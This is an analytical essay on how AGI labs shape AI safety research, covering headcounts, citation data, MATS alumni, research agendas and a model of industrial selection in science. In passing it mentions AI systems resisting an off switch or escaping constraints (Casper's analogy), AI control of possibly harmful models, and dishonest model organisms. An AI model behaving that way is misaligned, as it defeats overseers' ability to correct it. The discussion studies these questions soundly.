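# AGI labs' influence on AI safety research: how it may do harm, and how to weigh an increase in it

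## What the claim says and what counts as influence

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Other safety researchers test systems for dangerous abilities or study governance, the laws and company policies that might keep development safe. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety and capabilities research overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully usually also makes it a better product.

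An AGI lab is a company that says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. They employ many safety researchers, fund some research elsewhere, and decide which outsiders may study their models. Some people in the field think the labs already have too much influence over safety research and that giving them more does harm. Others answer that safety research protects nobody until the companies building the systems use it, so being close to the labs is worthwhile.

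### Who does the research, and how it moved to the labs

Small non-profits such as Redwood Research do much of the work outside the labs. METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators, organisations outside the labs that test the labs' models or review their safety practices. Universities have groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and governments have institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of the non-profits depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, most prominently Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with mentors, and many researchers publish on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. All of these, together with the labs, make up the safety research ecosystem. Its research portfolio is the way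 its people and money are divided among research questions.

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and advocacy. The count is based on a list of organisations and estimates from their websites, and commenters objected that it misses academics who do safety work without the label. They are probably right, but even if the field were twice as large, a few employers' hiring plans could change what it works on.

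None of the labs existed when the field began. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) starts the field's institutional history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI first aimed to build a friendly superintelligence itself, and only later turned mainly to the dangers of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), together with the success of neural networks at the time, drew talent and money to the field, and technology companies began to take up safety questions.

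OpenAI started in 2015. Two years later Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI that year, according to the grants listed in *Timeline of AI safety*. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021, and ChatGPT started a commercial race at the end of 2022. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Meanwhile, the oldest centres declined. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* records that the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and lists MIRI as an advocacy group from that year.

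Cost explains much of the move. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors could train a language model, but a leading model in 2025 needed 100,000 or more, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024, according to AI Index data cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to work on the best models, although some lab employees reported having little more access than academics.

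Researchers' move to the labs is not by itself evidence that the labs steer their work, because a researcher can join a lab to use its models and continue the same project.

### Three premises

The claim that more lab influence would be harmful breaks into three premises:

1. AGI labs already shape the safety research ecosystem heavily.
2. A further increase in their influence would do harm on balance.
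3. The size of the effect is hard to estimate.

People tend to confuse three questions: whether labs shape the field heavily, whether a further increase in their influence would do harm, and how hard that harm is to estimate. Suppose, crudely, that influence is a single quantity *x*, and that *H(x)* is the net harm it does, with benefits counting as negative harm. The first question is about how large *x* is today. The second is about whether the marginal harm, *H(x + d) − H(x)*, is above zero for a small increase *d*, which is different from whether the total harm *H(x)* is above zero. The third is about how well anyone knows the marginal harm.

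Any one of the premises can be true while the other two are false. Labs might dominate the field while a further increase in their influence did measurable good, for instance because lab staff noticed new kinds of misbehaviour first and pointed outsiders towards them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) makes the general point that industry incentives can serve the public interest but need not. Or labs might have little influence, and a small increase might do harm that is easy to count, as it would be if a lab affected the field only by blocking a few outside papers and somebody kept a list of them. Or labs might have little influence, and a further increase might be mildly useful to a degree that nobody could measure.

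As evidence, though, the premises are in tension. If the effect is so hard to estimate that it could as easily be good as bad, nobody has grounds to call it harmful. Someone who holds all three premises has to be surer that the effect is harmful than of its size. That is possible, just as a doctor can know that a drug is bad for a patient without knowing how bad, but they would need to argue for it.

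People often defend only part of the claim. *I don't think this captures the counterarguments well. So here is one*, a forum comment on who founds new safety organisations, states the premise that labs have heavy influence: most AI safety work, weighted by quality, already happens there, and prestige follows it. Remmelt Ellen firmly defends the claim of harm in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Two of his reasons are that alignment techniques help companies turn models into products, and that findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Both reasons concern what safety research does inside a lab, so one could accept them and still think that labs' influence on researchers elsewhere is harmless.

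### Casper's analogy and the reply to it

Stephen Casper (2024), in *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, argued that the companies resemble the AI system alignment researchers fear, one with slightly wrong goals and great ability. The companies must attract investors and users, which is not always the same as doing what is good for people. They compete for technical primacy and lobby governments, much as a power-seeking system would gather resources. They disclose selectively and have employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Casper compared the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 to a system resisting its off switch, and OpenAI's quiet removal of a ban on military contracts to a system escaping its constraints.

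He wanted more open criticism of the labs and of their influence over the alignment community, but he did not call for shutting the labs down. He granted that their influence does some good and that Anthropic, by almost every standard, prioritizes safety more than the other labs do.

A commenter who disclosed a job at Google DeepMind replied that Casper's reasoning proves too much, because it would count equally against individual safety researchers. The commenter argued that researchers need money, food and partners, that pursuing these does not line up perfectly with human welfare either, and that many researchers are technocrats who do not represent humanity well. Casper answered that individuals lack a lab's money, intelligence and power, and that a slightly wrong goal matters more when a powerful actor pursues it. Another commenter added that some individuals, such as Altman, are powerful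 too.

The reply succeeds against part of the post. Everyone has imperfect incentives, so a lab's imperfect incentives are not enough to show that the field would do better under someone else's influence. To show that, one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the lab's influence. But the swap works badly for the rest of Casper's list, because no ordinary researcher can bind hundreds of colleagues to silence or deny outsiders access to a leading model.

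A statistical argument that Casper did not give also supports treating a lab differently. Suppose *n* researchers each lean one way or another for private reasons, independently and with variance *σ²*. Their average lean then has variance *σ²/n*, which shrinks as the field grows. A lean they all share because they have the same employer, or hope to, does not shrink. How far this helps Casper depends on how independent researchers would be without the labs, and they may not be very independent. Transformer describes a community concentrated in London and the Bay Area, whose members often live and socialise together and draw on the same few donors, so reducing the labs' influence could increase that of another small group.

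A bigger gap in the post is that nearly all its examples concern how labs run themselves. These are reasons to distrust a lab's judgement, but they don't show how a lab's conduct would change what outsiders study, or what effect slightly more or less influence would have.

### Influence, control, capture and agreement

Influence is a lab's power to change what researchers study, who studies it, what they publish or what people believe, whether or not the lab intends the change. This definition leaves out intent, following *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with that of tobacco companies. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation made their documents public. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies, so they made no claim about motive and argued that the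 incentives created by industry money are enough to distort academic work. Requiring intent would make influence nearly impossible to establish for AGI labs too, and would turn discussions of it into arguments about the labs' sincerity.

Much influence doesn't involve misconduct either. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists selective publication, selective funding and restricted access to data among the ways a company can shape a science without fraud. The definition should include belief because a company's reputation can also shape a science. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained of a general attitude that "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". If that attitude is common, people will give weight to a lab's view of which risks matter before anyone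 has checked it.

Control is narrower than influence. A lab controls an outcome when it can decide it alone, as when it refuses to let an employee publish. It has no such power over a professor at Berkeley, though it may influence her a great deal.

Capture is a stronger word than influence, and writers use it loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which would include almost any successful lobbying. *Brainrot* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as regulation turning away from the public interest and towards particular groups. The useful sense for safety research is narrower still: a body whose job is to examine an industry is captured when it can no longer produce findings that would seriously hurt that industry. This is a test of ability,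 so a record of mild findings does not settle whether an evaluator is captured, since it may have found only mild problems. An evaluator could also hire former lab staff and still not be captured. The forum comment on new safety organisations describes prestige in the Bay Area as "captured" by the labs, but it means that the labs have strong influence, since prestige is not a body that examines an industry.

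*Law Proofing the Future* says that real capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulators. All three conditions hold for AGI labs.

Agreement with a lab is easy to mistake for influence by it. An outside researcher and a lab's staff may both think a problem is urgent because they have read about the same experiments. Labs also hire people who already agree with them, so an opinion shared by staff and outsiders may date from before the staff were hired. To tell influence from agreement, we have to ask whether the outsider would have held the same view, or chosen the same project, if the lab had been silent or absent.

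The field also influences the labs. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was an attempt to do so, as is every decision by a safety researcher to take a job at a lab. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers inside the labs did much to advance capabilities. Influence in one direction can increase influence in the other, as when a researcher brings an idea into a lab and former colleagues then follow the lab's work more closely. The two still need separate accounts, because the field may greatly influence the labs whether or not they influence it.

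### Four test cases

A lab influences other researchers if they imitate a paper it published and would otherwise have worked on something else, even if the lab never considered them. The recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, may be an example. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. But students who chose the topic because it looked promising to them would be agreeing with the lab, not influenced by it, and counting papers can't distinguish the two. Imitation isn't necessarily bad either, since the imitators are better off if the lab's paper was right.

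A lab that pays for a fellowship has influence over who does research, even if it never suggests a topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a sponsor picks, from a varied pool of scientists, those whose honest views already suit it, and then leaves them alone. Philosophers of science call the resulting change in a field industrial selection. The amount of influence therefore depends on who chooses the fellows. If the lab paid but fellows were chosen by lottery from qualified applicants, the field would grow and its mix of opinions would stay roughly that of the applicants. Real programmes fall between a lottery and selection by the lab. In an exchange about MATS, one participant thought a sceptic could see the programme as mainly a recruiting ground for the labs. Someone replying for the programme pointed to a mentor selection committee whose members think differently from one another,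 and to rules on declaring conflicts of interest.

The researcher who avoids a topic to stay employable is a harder case, since the lab has done nothing and may not even know that the researcher exists. This is still influence, because the prospect of a job at the lab changed what someone studied, even if the researcher misjudged the lab and it would have welcomed the work. Ngo gives a small example from his own past. He found that he had strongly downvoted a forum post critical of the community's deference to AGI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of the community alienating OpenAI. The same effect can grow unchecked inside a lab. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers shaped which projects people would take on at all, because nobody wants to spend months on something that won't be approved. Cases like these leave almost no evidence,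 because the papers were never written. If the staff of an independent evaluator all behaved this way, the evaluator would be captured even though nobody had given an order.

When a lab adopts an outsider's method, the field has influenced the lab, and also counting the adoption as lab influence would be double-counting. Adoption may even be the best thing that can happen to a piece of safety research. The claim concerns its effect on later projects. If other researchers see the adoption and choose topics based on what a lab would be likely to use, the lab has begun to shape the research portfolio. Work that no lab would want to adopt, such as a case for stopping a product, then becomes less attractive.

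## How much of AI safety research the AGI labs already shape

By most counts, AGI labs employ a minority of AI safety researchers, and most graduates of the field's largest training programme work elsewhere. But the labs' safety papers are cited far more than those of leading universities, and the strategy that receives most of the field's resources got its name from a researcher who has led alignment teams at two labs. The premise that labs heavily shape the field therefore has good support if it concerns whose work gets attention, but weaker support if it concerns who employs the researchers or writes the most papers. How far labs decide what outsiders study is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is only suggestive.

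### Staff by employer

The 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time safety workers includes only 105 at the labs, or about 10 percent. It lists 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten governance staff at each of the last two. The compiler inferred the size of lab teams from their research agendas and published work, and included only teams that work on safety full-time. Several readers thought the lab figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

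In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The labs had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. Glass.ai found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. It counted broadly, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" and even participants in bug bounties. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its key teams.

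The four companies have more than 11,000 employees, so the 373 people Glass.ai counted make up about 3 percent of their staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) similarly put safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at each of five labs. The field is so small that a lab can employ a good part of it while spending very little of its payroll on safety.

Arb Research also estimated that more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its outputs. Most of them belong to the labs' post-training teams, which turn a raw model into a usable product. Whether they are safety researchers depends on the definition, and the choice makes a large difference:

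| Who counts as lab safety staff | At labs | Elsewhere | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the 2025 count | 105 | 995 | 10% |
| Everyone Glass.ai found | 373 | 995 | 27% |
| Glass.ai's total plus 500 post-training staff | 873 | 995 | 47% |

The last two rows probably overstate the labs' share, because they use a loose definition for the labs and a strict one for everyone else. The 2025 count misses many academics, and some post-training staff are presumably already among Glass.ai's 373. A reasonable guess is that the labs' share is about a quarter, and no row shows them with a majority.

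### Weighting people by talent

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, gave a higher figure in 2026. He estimated that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models. He mentioned this in passing in an argument about the labs' incentives, and listed no names or weights.

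His estimate is compatible with the headcounts. Suppose that labs employ a fraction *s* of the field's researchers and that the average lab researcher counts for *w* outsiders. The labs' weighted share is then

*ws / (ws + 1 − s)*.

If 30 of 100 researchers work at labs, the labs' share is 30 percent by headcount. If each of those 30 counts as much as three outside researchers, the labs' weighted share is 90 out of 160, or 56 percent. In general, if *s* is the labs' share by headcount and each lab researcher counts as much as *w* outsiders, the weighted share is more than half when *w* is greater than *(1 − s)/s*. Using Glass.ai's total, Habryka is right if *w* is at least 2.7 on average. Using the 2025 count, *w* would have to be about 9.5.

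A weight above one seems likely, since labs offer high pay and prestige and can choose among many applicants. A weight of almost three is also possible, because a few exceptional people can raise an average a lot. But nobody has measured the weight, and the obvious proxies don't work well. Counting someone as talented because a lab hired them would be circular. Citations partly reflect a lab's computing power, models and fame, so a researcher who moved from a university to a lab might be cited more without becoming more able.

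Weights also depend on what someone thinks the field needs. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, and every organisation listed under that heading in the 2025 count is outside the labs. Someone who thinks alignment requires progress there would give these theorists a high weight, while someone who thinks it requires experiments on large models would favour lab staff. Habryka knows the field well and his estimate is plausible, but an equally informed person could agree with him about who works where and still reach 30 percent.

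### Papers and citations

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the output of five companies with that of six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

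They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out promotional posts and system cards, the documents companies release to describe a new model and its testing. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

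They then looked for safety and reliability papers in two stages. A keyword filter, with words such as "alignment", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model checked the rest and rejected about two-thirds of them, leaving 1,178 papers, 383 corporate and 795 academic. An OpenAI model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

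Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies wrote 255 of 693 safety papers, or 37 percent.

They do much better on citations. For generative AI research of every kind, with credit split in the same way, the totals were:

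| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies wrote 30 percent of the papers and received 60 percent of the citations. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, though only Google DeepMind wrote more safety papers than any of the universities. The companies' choice of topics does not explain the difference. In a regression that controlled for topic, a corporate paper's chance of being in the most-cited 1 percent was as high as 9 percent, compared with 2 percent or less for an academic paper.

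A handful of papers can change these totals. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. In this case the error makes the companies look less influential than they are.

Even with more complete data, it would be unclear what a citation means. Researchers cite a paper because they used its model or test, because they disagree with it, or because everyone else cites it. The paper on following instructions describes a method that became standard for building chatbots, so many of its citations presumably come from people not doing safety research. Citations also don't show who had an idea first, and Strauss and colleagues remark that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine. Above all, a citation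 does not show that the citing researcher would otherwise have worked on something else.

The sample contains no universities outside the United States, no government institutes and no non-profits such as Redwood Research or METR, so 37 percent is the companies' share of the sample, not of the field. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI but not posts by independent researchers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Their definition of safety also includes work on privacy and bias, much of which has little to do with preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

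The definition of safety research can completely change which organizations rank highest. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown University count that used a broad definition and found about 30,000 papers over five years. OpenAI was not a major contributor. The count ended in 2022, before much of the labs' growth, and it also shows that a lab can look small when researchers count papers and ignore their reception.

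### The topics companies favour

The companies in the Strauss sample concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Universities did most of the cited work on ethics and bias, which the companies had largely given up. Strauss and colleagues worried most about the neglect of harm that appears after a product's release, such as misinformation, manipulation of users and mistakes in medical or financial advice. Only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with these areas.

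The figure for universities was 6 percent, so academics neglected them nearly as much. The gap was wider on some topics. Academics published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, while in medicine the counts were 53 and 9. On accuracy, which covered hallucinations and coding errors, the gap almost disappeared, with 28 academic papers and 24 corporate ones. Companies probably care about accuracy because customers notice when a model makes things up. All these numbers are small and come from keyword searches, but they suggest that commercial usefulness affects which product risks a company studies.

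Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that an AI system might itself become an unlikely but catastrophic danger. They trace this ideology to thinkers outside the labs, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say it spread through the companies and later to universities. If they are right, the safety field is itself partly responsible for the prominence of alignment research in the labs.

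In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They used a narrower definition, covering only technical research meant to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents. Stein-Perlman's forum post on the study, *IAPS* (2024), repeats their warning that three approaches might progress slowly without outside effort or money: model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them), safety when many AI systems interact, and the design of systems that are safe from the start.

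These gaps may be smaller than they look. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's post that the data missed about half of the company's work in that area. Gaps can also close quickly. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's 2025 output includes a paper that tests lie detection on a varied set of dishonest models, the kind of work Delaney and colleagues had found lacking.

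Publications are a poor guide to what labs do internally. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles, and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. They also said that labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, but publish safety work more freely. Safety research therefore makes up a larger share of what labs publish than of what they do, which may help explain why so few people can have such visible output.

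### Where trainees go

MATS, the largest training programme, is funded by philanthropists and is the best place to see where newcomers end up. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS reported 446 alumni and said that about 80 percent of them worked directly in AI safety or security. A later MATS announcement gave a total of more than 500 alumni but applied the 80 percent figure only to those who had graduated before 2025.

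In a forum discussion, Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, estimated that 22 percent of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, which is 27 percent of the alumni in safety jobs. About 2 percent of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. Someone arguing with Kidd at first mistook the 27 percent for the share at frontier labs, but it covers all for-profit companies, including many start-ups. Adding the 22 and 2 percent therefore gives an upper limit of roughly 24 percent for the share of alumni at the labs. The true figure is probably well below that, since about 10 percent of alumni have co-founded start-ups.

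The estimate for capabilities work is less reliable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported a survey of 72 people, 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 49 percent worked on alignment or control, 29 percent did alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent, or one person, worked on capabilities. According to an erratum from MATS, three alumni in all had reported capabilities work, two of them too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did "alignment and pretraining" there, and one was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. People in such jobs could reasonably have reported their work as either alignment or capabilities.

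In another exchange, someone replying on behalf of MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80 percent work in safety, about 10 percent work on capabilities. That is consistent with 2 percent doing so at frontier labs only if most of the alumni in capabilities work at other companies.

A newer survey by MATS (2026) had 123 responses from the third quarter of 2025, and MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its table puts between 50 and 100 percent of each cohort at frontier labs, and between 83 and 100 percent at AI safety organisations. The accompanying summary says that 50 to 80 percent or more work at safety non-profits or companies. The frontier-lab column is hard to reconcile with that summary or with Kidd's figures, so readers would need to know how MATS defined it before relying on it.

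Labs can affect trainees who never join them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme. After two rounds of screening, groups of mentors ranked the remaining applicants, and about 120 received offers. Some of the mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so lab employees help choose people who may spend their careers at non-profits. In late 2025 MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of them from labs, to learn how to prepare candidates better.

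Kidd and a critic argued about the effect of this demand in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The critic said that recent fellows were better at machine learning but knew less about why AI might be dangerous, and that MATS was following the money, because the employers with the most to spend want machine-learning researchers. Kidd disputed the claim about fellows' knowledge but agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. He thought this was a good thing and attributed it to the field's move from theory to experiments.

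Both may be right. A field that does more experiments needs more people who can run them, and METR needs them as much as Anthropic does. But the field turned to experiments partly because labs built models worth experimenting on, so the labs may also have caused some of the non-profits' demand for these people.

A lab has more say over its own fellowship than over MATS, because its staff can choose the fellows and the projects as well as the mentors. Glass.ai counted safety fellows on temporary contracts as lab staff, so some of the 373 people it counted may soon work elsewhere. They would then no longer be counted as lab staff, but would keep whatever interests and contacts they had acquired at the lab.

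### Who sets the research questions

Some labs tell outsiders what research they would like done. Arb Research lists a general plan for technical safety from Google DeepMind and several documents from Anthropic, including *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. It found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. Governments also make lists of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised to encourage public and private investment in safety research.

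A lab's published list of recommended research topics proves little about its influence unless people follow it. A good test would compare how much outsiders worked on those topics before and after the lab published the list, using topics the lab left out as a control. Even then, the lab might have recommended topics that were about to become popular anyway.

Better evidence comes from Kidd's interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said the field's main strategy, measured by money and people, is to build an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and then let it do much of the remaining work. The term for such a system, "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), comes from Jan Leike, who used to lead a team on aligning superintelligent systems at OpenAI and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic.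 The strategy suits the labs, since it requires somebody to keep building more capable systems.

This is limited evidence of the labs' influence. Kidd's measure included the labs' own staff and spending, so a strategy popular inside the labs could rank first even if no outsider had adopted it. Kidd first described the strategy as AI control, which means getting useful work from an AI system while assuming it may try to cause harm. Control is a speciality of Redwood Research, a non-profit. Anyone who expects AGI within a decade also has a reason, independent of the labs, to want AI systems to do research that humans would not finish in time.

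Interpretability is a more specific example. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published poor results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, and said it would give them lower priority. It also set out a more "pragmatic" vision for the field. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, later mentioned the recent turn towards pragmatic interpretability to Kidd and wondered whether there was still room for attempts to understand models completely. Kidd thought there was plenty. The lab's change of mind seems to have altered which research looked worth doing, but researchers who dropped sparse autoencoders because of the poor results were not just following a lab.

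The universities in the Strauss sample kept working on bias after the companies lost interest, which suggests that labs don't set the agenda for everyone. But professors in established fields have their own journals and funders. A MATS fellow hoping for a job at Anthropic has more reason to care what Anthropic recommends, and the comparison included neither fellows nor the non-profits that hire many of them.

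## How a sponsor can change a field while every researcher stays honest

Industrial selection can change a field even if no researcher changes her plans to suit a sponsor, the way a fellow might by picking a topic because Anthropic recommends it. It works because researchers who get a sponsor's help publish more and train more students than their colleagues do. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models this mathematically and takes its main example from a disaster in heart medicine.

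### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so in the 1970s it seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether the patients who took it survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more hopeful, judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias. They could measure that in days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more.

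Drug companies approached Morganroth and Winkle. They held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker said that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients in research. Critics attended but gave none of the talks on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Suppression of arrhythmias gradually became the standard measure, even among researchers with no industry money. Winkle then noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still favoured the drugs kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels.

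In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies. He could honestly say that money had not changed his mind, because the companies had chosen him for what he already thought. Many industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But the case involves more than selection. Winkle did change his mind, and his colleagues could see what he lost by doing so. Someone whose views stay the same for eight years may be sincere and also have an incentive not to look too hard for problems.

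Ordinary scientific rules can hide a danger too. In a recollection published by the James Lind Library, a researcher describes a trial of lorcainide, another heart-rhythm drug. His team saw that death rates differed between the drug and placebo groups. Because they had not named death as an outcome in advance, they followed accepted practice and attributed the difference to chance.

### The model

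Holman and Bruner adapted a model of scientific communities by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In their version, twenty scientists compare two actions. Action A, withholding a drug, succeeds with probability *p*ᴬ = 0.5, and action B, giving the drug, succeeds with probability *p*ᴮ = 0.45. A is better, but the scientists don't know that.

The scientists also use different methods, such as different definitions of a successful treatment. The model represents this by giving scientist *i* her own success rates, *p*ᵢᴬ and *p*ᵢᴮ. It draws them from normal distributions centred on the true rates, with variance *σ²*. A larger *σ²* means a more diverse community. Each round then has three steps:

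1. Each scientist performs whichever action she thinks is better *E*ᵢ times. This number is her productivity, and it starts somewhere between 50 and 100.
2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using her own results and those of the scientists she is connected to.
3. With probability 0.02, a random scientist leaves. The newcomer who replaces her has random beliefs and productivity, but copies the method of an existing scientist. The chance of copying scientist *k* is *E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ, which is *k*'s share of all the trials in the community.

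The sponsor funds scientist *i* if *p*ᵢᴮ > *p*ᴮ + *T*. With *T* = 0.03, it funds anyone whose method makes the drug succeed more than 48 percent of the time. Funding adds *F* trials to a scientist's productivity each round and has no other effect on her. She doesn't know what the sponsor wants, and she bases her beliefs on the evidence.

With the extra trials, her colleagues see more of her data, and newcomers are more likely to copy her. If the sponsor adds 100 trials to the 75 she would have run anyway, she becomes 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

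Even without a sponsor, the community found the better action less often as methods became more diverse, because some methods make B look better than A. If the standard deviation *σ* is 0.03, about 12 percent of scientists have such a method. Adding a sponsor made the community less reliable, and a more generous sponsor made it less reliable still. But the sponsor had no effect when everyone used the same method, because nobody then qualified for its money. If *σ* is 0.03, about 16 percent of scientists would qualify at the start.

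The mechanism seems to weaken as the gap between A and B grows. Here the gap is only five percentage points. If it were 20 points and *σ* was still 0.03, almost nobody's method would favour B, and the sponsor would have no one useful to fund. Industrial selection is therefore most dangerous when the truth is hard to see, as it was with the heart drugs until somebody counted the deaths in a large trial.

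An independent funder can make things worse. Holman and Bruner added one to their model that supported every scientist who ran more than 75 trials a round. A scientist who runs 60 trials on her own doesn't qualify, but 20 more paid for by the sponsor take her to 80, so both then support her. The community became more reliable when the funder didn't count sponsored trials. In the heart-drug case, some industry-funded researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

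Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the sponsor in this model can see each scientist's success rate before she has done any work, which no real company can. They built a version in which the sponsor learns by trial and error. Over 400 cycles, it chooses which of 100 scientists to fund, becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked, and learns nothing about those it doesn't fund. This sponsor still disrupted the scientists' agreement on the truth, and when their methods were diverse enough, it could lead them to agree on the wrong answer.

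This answers the objection about knowledge, but the new model assumes that only funded scientists produce evidence and that the sponsor can fund as many as it likes. When the sponsor is the only funder, it decides where all the new evidence comes from, and no AGI lab is in that position.

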